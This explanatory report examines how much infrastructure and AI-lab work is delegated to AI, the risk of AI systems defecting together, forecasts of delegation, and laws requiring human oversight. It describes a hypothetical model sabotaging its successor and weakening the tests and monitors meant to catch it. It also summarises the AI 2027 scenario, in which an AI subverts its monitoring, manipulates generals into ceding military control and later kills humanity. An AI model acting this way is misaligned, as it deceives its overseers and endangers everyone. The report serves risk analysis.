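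An accidental failure of software that only informs people has already contributed to a disaster. In August 2003 the alarm system at an Ohio electricity company stopped working without warning, and its operators did not realise for more than an hour how serious their problems were. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

A cyberattack in Ukraine in December 2015 was closer to a defection, because the attackers tried to prevent recovery. They took over control-room computers at three electricity companies, opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that the companies needed to close the breakers remotely. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours.

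The companies recovered because they still had crews and breakers that could be operated by hand. A larger attack would have required more crews or more time. If one crew can restore five substations in six hours, six crews can restore 30 in that time. Restoring 3,000 substations as quickly would take 600 crews, and 60 crews would need two and a half days. A company that dismisses its crews because AI runs the network well lowers its decisive threshold, even if the AI's share of the work stays the same.

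### Water, telecoms, hospitals and banking

Water utilities have also relied on manual operation. When hackers took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, staff switched the station to manual and kept the water flowing.

Telecoms companies can have more trouble recovering, because their engineers may depend on the network they are trying to repair. In July 2022 a faulty update cut off more than 12 million customers of the Canadian company Rogers, many of them for about a day. Rogers staff relied on the same network and at first struggled to reach one another. No AI agent was involved, but if a defecting agent had caused the outage, the people trying to stop it would have had the same difficulty.

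Most AI in hospitals still advises staff. A US government analysis found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024. Such a model might estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating, and a doctor or nurse then decides what to do.

Figures from banking come closer to the three grades. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. A use could be a chatbot for staff or a system that screens every card payment, so the fully autonomous uses could account for much more or less than 2% of all decisions. The survey also predates most of the growth in AI agents.

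Official guidance favours keeping AI in an advisory role in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. In joint principles published in December 2025, American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They recommend that operators keep people responsible and have a safe way to keep running if the AI fails. They also suggest sending data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent way into the control network. An AI system outside the network could not open a breaker by itself, though it could still mislead its operators.

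### What usage logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how closely people supervise agents. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. A tool call is a single action with outside software, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic's AI, Claude, classified each call in the sample.

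Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

The 73% figure is probably too high. When researchers checked the classifications, Claude had sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, but had almost never missed it where it existed. But customers may have reviewed some of the results later, where Anthropic could not see it.

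Anthropic does not report how many actions were both irreversible and unsupervised. Of every 1,000 actions, about 270 had no apparent human involvement and 8 were irreversible, so the overlap could be between 0 and 8. If irreversible actions were as likely as any others to go unsupervised, about 2 in every 1,000 actions would be both, or roughly 2,000 in the whole sample.

Even the 0.8% may understate what agents could do together, because it comes from classifying each action separately. Deleting either a database or its only backup can be undone while the other exists, but if one agent deletes the database and another deletes the backup, the data can't be recovered.

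People supervised AI agents less on harder tasks. They were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). One reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that half of the agent's stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Because the growth was steady across model releases, Anthropic concluded that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, people could quickly delegate more to them without any technical advance.

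New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring can protect well against mistakes in software, which people can test and correct. It protects against a defection only if someone notices in time and the damage is reversible.

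Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. These questions help when a model has misunderstood its instructions, but a defecting model could stop asking them.

The data cover one company's models and end in early 2026. Many of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether agents that placed financial trades were using real money.

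### Work at AI companies

AI companies have delegated an unusually large share of their own work to AI. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that engineers approve that code, and that no one has measured the share for the whole software industry. In a survey by the company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

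Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September the figure was over 90%, according to a stock-market filing quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

Writing code is only part of AI research, and the figures for research are lower.

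| Work | Company | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code that AI generated and engineers approved | Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Code contributions that Claude wrote | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | September 2026 | 26% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished without human help | OpenAI | November 2026 | 46% |

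The 26% comes from Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and the 46% from Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. At OpenAI, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

Claude is best at experiments whose goal someone else has set. In one recurring test, it has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

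AI agents have also done more open-ended research. Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

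People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

Humans may not keep this lead in judgement for long. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, with access to the session's outcome, chose the model's suggestion over the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher's choice could have been improved.

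Reviewing all this work is becoming difficult. Europa Press reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to check 200 lines a day for a colleague would now have 9,000 to check, which would take more than 22 hours at 400 lines an hour. An automated reviewer, also Claude, now reads every proposed change. A test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. Those bugs were accidents, not deliberate sabotage. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code might miss the same mistakes or, in a joint defection, share the author's aims.

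### METR's assessment of Anthropic

When code output rises 45-fold, research speed rises by less. Anthropic said an earlier eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll, 130 of its research staff gave a median estimate of four times the output, which the company also considered somewhat too high. Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that if the code was as good as before, the eightfold increase implied that each researcher's effective output had at least doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

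METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the overall effect. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its estimate on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

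For the central measurement, METR used an index that combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models the analysis includes and how it treats the tests. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to METR, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

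Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that AI progress made a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. Unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to sustain, but outsiders cannot test them.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, out of a total of 1.9, or nearly 40% of all Anthropic's current progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. However, METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

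Readers cannot check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

If METR is right, individual researchers must have sped up far more than twofold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, the methods would have to improve three times as fast as before to double the total without faster growth in computing.

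Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, finding improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. One estimate raises this to about ten times because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The estimate depends on the model used, though. If only labour mattered, two to three times as much would have been enough at the start.

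Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when the company observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic said it might meet the threshold imminently, based on what it expected from future models. Cotra thinks METR's findings suggest that it had already met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic warns that its data arrive late, so it may recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

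### Why a tiny share of the world's work may matter

If 20,000 people build the world's leading AI models, they make up about 0.0006% of a global workforce of 3.5 billion. Handing all their work to AI would barely raise AI's share of the world's work, but the models they build do much of the work AI does elsewhere.

A defecting model at an AI company could try to give its successor the same hidden goal. If that company's models did 30% of the AI work in some country, one successful sabotage could raise the correlated fraction there from almost zero to 30% at the next update, without anyone delegating more work to AI. The model could also weaken the tests and monitoring software meant to expose the change, if it had helped to write them.

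AI companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model at OpenAI, so a laboratory may face a dangerous model before outside researchers can study it.

An AI system that writes 90% of a laboratory's code is still far from controlling the next model, because any sabotage would have to survive further training and testing and go unnoticed by the people who choose what to build and release. Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to let Claude design successive generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight, and is considering rules that would keep people in charge.

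A company that discovered sabotage could go back to an older model and older code. But Anthropic's last codebase written almost entirely by people dates from early 2025, so returning to it would mean giving up nearly two years of work, and that amount grows every month. Faster progress also leaves less time to discover a model's hidden goal before the next model inherits it.

### Sectors by grade

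Few of the published figures fit a single grade. "No figure here" leaves open whether anyone has measured that share.

| Sector | AI advises | AI acts after approval | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No figure here; used in forecasting | No figure here | No figure here; conventional software does the second-by-second control |
| Water | No figure here | No figure here | No figure here |
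| Telecoms | No figure here | No figure here | No figure here |
| Hospitals | 71% of US hospitals use predictive AI (2024) | No figure here | No figure here |
| British finance | 45% of AI uses involve no automated decisions (2024) | 53% are partly automated, with or without approval | 2% of AI uses |
| Agents on Anthropic's public interface | Not separated from approval | At most 73% of actions involve a person | At least 27% of actions show no human involvement |
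| Software industry | Unmeasured | Unmeasured; 75% of new code at Google | Unmeasured |
| AI laboratories | No figure here | Over 90% of code at Anthropic, with an unknown part checked only by AI | 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI |

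## Forecasts of delegation through the 2030s

Forecasting how much AI will run requires predicting both what AI will be able to do and what people will let it do. An AI system might match a good air traffic controller in 2028 and still direct no aircraft in 2040. Most published forecasts predict only what AI will be able to do. Cotra and Lee's dates for self-sufficient AI are a partial exception, since they also depend on deployment.

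### The *AI 2027* scenario

The most detailed attempt to predict both is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It puts human-level AI in 2027, which the forecasters considered the single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. They consider everything after 2026 much less certain, and think progress during 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes. People slow down and stay in control in one of the two endings, and the table follows the other ending.

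| Date in the scenario | AI systems | What people let them do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best programmers working 30 times as fast | Write OpenBrain's code |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, thinking about 50 times as fast as people | Do most of the research and run the company's cybersecurity |
| December 2027 | About 400,000 copies of Agent-5 | Advise cabinet members, leaders of Congress and generals |
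| 2028 | Agent-5, now on public release | Run military systems and plan new industrial zones |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1, a joint American and Chinese successor | Run a robot economy that covers much of the planet |

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that OpenBrain, its fictional AI company, will use only about 6% of its computing power to run its AI researchers. The share serving outside customers would fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027 as research takes priority, but the company would grow so fast that customers would still get about 24 times as much computing power as in 2024.

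The government adopts AI slowly at first. In late 2026 the Defense Department wants more of it for cyber operations and data analysis, but its purchasing rules cause delays. In August 2027 officials are still asking whether they can safely connect AI to military command networks. That autumn, researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.

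According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could plausibly keep control. Agent-5 commands no army then, and people could probably still disconnect it, so it avoids an open coup and gains influence by giving good advice. In 2028 it persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they set aside their discomfort with removing people from decisions. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The armed forces hand over their systems only after the point of no return, on the advice of an AI that benefits from the handover.

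The scenario gives no percentage for how much AI runs at that moment, but the number of copies allows a rough estimate. It likens an Agent-5 assistant to an excellent employee working at 100 times normal speed. At that speed, 400,000 copies would do as much work per hour as 40 million people, about 1% of a global workforce of 3.5 billion. If they worked around the clock, their work would equal about 5% of the world's working hours. The estimate leaves out less capable AI that other people use. Apart from speed, it also treats Agent-5's work as equal to a person's, although Agent-5 is far more capable.

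Even in 2028, nearly all of Agent-5's important decisions formally require human approval, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has subverted the system that monitors it. An auditor who counted only the systems with formal permission to act alone would have found a defecting share near zero.

The two countries' AI systems then agree on a treaty under which Consensus-1 replaces them both. This removes the last rival AI, so the correlated fraction rises to almost 100%. Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it waits until then because AI could by that point have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

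The physical part of the scenario is the hardest to believe. In it, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, nearly 190 times the rate of humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030, even if demand surged in 2027. The comparison is not exact, because the scenario includes other kinds of robot and assumes that superintelligent AI redesigns the factories. If the robots arrived later, the killing would also happen later, but people would still have lost control in 2027.

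### The November 2026 update

The scenario's forecasts have changed several times. In July 2025, the median date for AI that can replace the best programmers became a year and a half later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly in August 2026.

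A much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all the human ones than have the best human researchers and no AI. This is close to what Cotra calls research parity. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

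METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason. Its figures imply that AI alone has made progress there about 1.7 times as fast as before. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

The group then tried several ways of projecting the date of the first milestone:

| Method | Result |
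|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Projection of staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods draw on much of the same recent evidence about one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had been so wrong, so the corrected version may also be wrong.

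The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. That assumption already looks less likely to hold than it did in early November. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI has also called for a slower pace but has not committed to specific measures.

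Both milestones concern what AI systems can do, so AI companies could reach them even if no hospital, bank or electricity company delegated more to AI than it does now. The AI companies themselves would probably delegate research to AI almost at once, since a company that preferred AI researchers to human ones would have good reason to use them.

### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey that includes questions about AI use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Few of the survey's questions measure delegation directly.

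| Question | Median expert | Does it measure delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists, 2030 | 18% | Only loosely, because a person is still working |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, end of 2030 | 20% | Yes |
| Share of US electricity that AI uses, 2030 | 7% | No |
| Share of US adults who use AI for companionship daily, 2030 | 15% | No |

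Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a forecast of self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips, which was 0.27% in late 2024. The public's forecast for 2030 was 12%. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question covers only cars at "Level 4" or above, which drive themselves within a set area and need nobody ready to take the wheel.

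The experts behind these medians disagreed widely. For 2040, the most optimistic quarter predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States, while the least optimistic quarter predicted 10%. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. A small play-money market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, shows a similar spread on the panel's question about work. It gave a 15% chance to a share below 10% and a 20% chance to a share above half. Because the market is small and uses play money, its odds are a weak guide to what informed people believe.

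The panel's dates for human-level AI are far later than the AI Futures Project's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey's definition of human-level AI requires a commercial product that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did arrive, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065.

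Some of the panel's forecasts of ability already look too low. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. In the spring survey, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

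Forecasters who underestimate what AI can do may still be right about how fast people adopt it. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, gave about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024 and, according to Fortune, more than half a million in November 2026. Its weekly rides doubled about every 14 months. Driverless taxis would have to grow faster than that to reach the 20% of trips that the experts forecast.

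### Forecasts for particular sectors

Transport has the most specific forecasts, although many come from consultancies and data companies that sell research to the industry. S&P Global (2025) expects autonomous vehicles to make up about 0.5% of new light vehicles sold in the United States in 2035, or 85,000, and 1.3% in mainland China, or 375,000. Their share of taxi trips could be much larger, since a robotaxi can carry passengers all day while most private cars stand parked.

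Forecast dates for driverless vehicles have tended to slip. World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* notes that early forecasts put driverless cars in mass use during the 2020s, and projects more gradual adoption. According to a summary by Connected Automated Driving, also titled *Autonomous Vehicles*, the study expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. McKinsey surveyed industry experts in 2023 and again for *Where to next*. Between the two surveys, the expected date for large-scale robotaxi use moved from 2029 to 2030, and for viable driverless trucking from 2031 to 2032.

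Comparable numbers are scarce elsewhere. Energy forecasts usually predict how much electricity AI will consume, which is a poor guide to how much of the grid it will control. In trading, the IMF's contacts expected human involvement to last until sometime between 2027 and 2029. In defence, Ukraine's plan for all-robot frontline logistics is a target rather than a forecast.

For business as a whole, the consultancy Deloitte (2026) found that 61% of the American executives it surveyed expected most of their AI agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Only 5% of organisations described their processes as highly prepared for agents. Deloitte sells advice on this transition, and executives' expectations are weaker evidence than a forecast with a track record. The answers also concern how autonomous a company's agents are rather than how much of its work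 they do, so a company with two autonomous agents and 10,000 employees would fulfil the prediction.

### How growth rates determine the date

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few users remain to convert. A simple model of this curve doubles the odds, here the ratio of AI's share of a function to people's share, at regular intervals. If AI handles 2% of a function and people handle the other 98%, the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. As the odds keep doubling, AI's share approaches 100% but never exceeds it.

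If the odds double every year, they go from 1 to 49 to 2 to 49, then 4 to 49, and so on. The share rises from 2% to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%, passing half during the sixth year. The exact time comes from a formula in which *p* is the starting share:

years until half = years per doubling × log₂((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

If AI starts with 2% of a function, its odds (the ratio of AI's share to the rest) must double about 5.6 times before it handles half. That would take about 5.6 years if the odds doubled every year, and about 17 years if they doubled every three years.

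| Share today | Odds double every year | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.6 years | 15.3 years | 22.9 years |
| 2% | 5.6 years | 11.2 years | 16.8 years |
| 4% | 4.6 years | 9.2 years | 13.8 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years | 7.0 years | 10.6 years |

An error in today's share therefore matters much less than an error in the growth rate. If the true share is 4% and a survey finds 2%, the forecast is off by one doubling. But a forecaster who assumes the odds double every year, when they actually double every three years, gets the date wrong by more than 11 years. Regulators who want early warning would learn more from repeating a rough survey every six months than from one precise survey.

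The expert panel's forecasts imply very different growth rates for different functions. Its median forecast for the share of American work hours assisted by AI rises from 4% in 2025 to 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, so the ratio of assisted to unassisted hours doubles about every two years. If that continued, AI would assist with half of work hours by around 2035. For driverless ride-hailing, the experts' forecast implies a doubling of the equivalent ratio every 11 months, reaching half of all trips by late 2032. The public's lower forecast implies a doubling every 13 months, which delays that point only until early 2034.

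These dates extend the curves beyond the years that the panel forecast and assume that nothing intervenes. Adoption can level off early. Electronic trading, for example, has stayed near 59% of the currency market for three years. Delegation of a function may also stop at 30% because AI cannot do the rest, or because the law forbids it.

The decisive threshold may also be well below half. On the same curve, the AI share of a function grows from 2% to 10% in 2.4 years if the odds double every year, and in 7.3 years if they double every three years. There might be time to train a new generation of engineers to take over by hand at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

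### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow growth in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt those products. They argue that adoption can move no faster than people, organisations and laws change. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades too.

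They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. For example, a widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Such failures make hospitals more careful about the next program. If the pattern holds, AI could take over a large share of office work while power grids and operating theatres still relied mainly on people. A joint defection would then be easier to reverse than one would expect from AI's overall share of work.

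Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always rewards haste. Cruise, an American robotaxi company, lost its California operating permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Its owner later closed the robotaxi business, while Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept growing.

The opposing view is that AI can do much of the work of adopting AI. Factory owners in 1900 had to wait for human engineers to redesign their buildings. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 designs the new factories and directs the builders through their phones and smart glasses, and governments waive planning rules in special zones because they fear falling behind. *AI 2027* cites the Second World War, when countries quickly converted car factories to make planes and tanks.

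Competition between armies may also be harder to restrain than competition between taxi companies, because regulators can suspend a taxi company's permit but have no such power over an enemy army. The number of missions by Ukraine's ground robots has doubled about every four and a half months this year, though people still steer most of the robots.

Some delays would remain even with unlimited AI labour. If a regulator requires a control system to work through five winters before it runs a national grid alone, adding more AI copies would not shorten the trial. Simulations might persuade the regulator to accept a shorter one, but only if it trusted them. Physical work has a similar limit. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* points out that eliminating 7 million manual jobs would take a great many robots.

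In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If both are severe, AI improves a little, automates a little more and improves again over many years. *AI 2027* assumes that better software largely overcomes the obstacles to progress. AI research can then accelerate inside a few companies long before the rest of the economy changes. METR's findings at Anthropic fit that part of the scenario better than they fit a uniformly slow scenario.

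In a joint essay in November 2025, authors from both camps agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that AI should not yet control critical systems. They disagree mainly about how soon more capable AI will arrive and how much institutions could still slow it down afterwards.

Slow adoption of AI offers the least protection against influence through advice, because a minister can start consulting a chatbot in an afternoon, while an electricity company may need years to rebuild its control room around AI. In *AI 2027*, such consultations cause people to lose their last good chance of control while most factories, hospitals and power stations have barely changed.

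## Laws that require a human in charge

A law could keep AI's share of a function below the decisive threshold even if AI could do all of it. For example, a parliament could ban electricity companies from letting AI open circuit breakers. Few existing laws cap delegation this way. Most require oversight, meaning that a person must be able to watch the system and intervene. A company can often comply with such a law while AI makes every decision.

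### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the broadest oversight rule, and it applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or similar means. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it.

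None of this limits how many decisions the system makes. The article requires human confirmation only for matches from remote biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

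The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, asylum decisions and the safety components of electricity and water supply. Annex I covers products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act exempts military systems completely. It may also leave out some of the most important civilian ones, because its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed to make it function. An AI that detects dangerous water pressure fits that description better than one that dispatches a country's electricity.

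Article 14 does not apply to anyone yet. It was due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026 and for Annex I products a year later. The European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, partly so that technical standards and guidelines would be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. If AI's share of a function doubled every year, it would grow about 2.5-fold during the 16 months added for Annex III.

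### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then choose its own targets without a person approving each attack. In principle, one decision could release 500 drones that each choose a target.

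The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. But the commander sets those limits. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They need not review supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, where there may be no time for a person to respond.

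"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the term vague when it revised the directive. Breaking Defense found that the revision made the policy clearer without adding major new limits.

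Some weapons can already operate with more autonomy than their users allow. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although an operator has made the final decision to attack. An army with thousands of such drones could greatly increase the unconfirmed part of the defecting-share formula just by changing its operating procedures.

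The directive also leaves out cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. Unless the Pentagon counts targeting software as a weapon, as CSIS recommends, the review could cover every drone in a unit but omit the program that assigns targets to all of them.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

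A Senate committee wants to put the main requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft, completed in June, would require human supervision, a way to stop each weapon, a fallback to manual control and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it too would regulate how people supervise autonomous weapons without limiting their number. The same year's budget request would cut funding for the office that tests these weapons by two-thirds.

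Written requirements also do not guarantee compliance. A congressional watchdog found that some Pentagon AI projects do not closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

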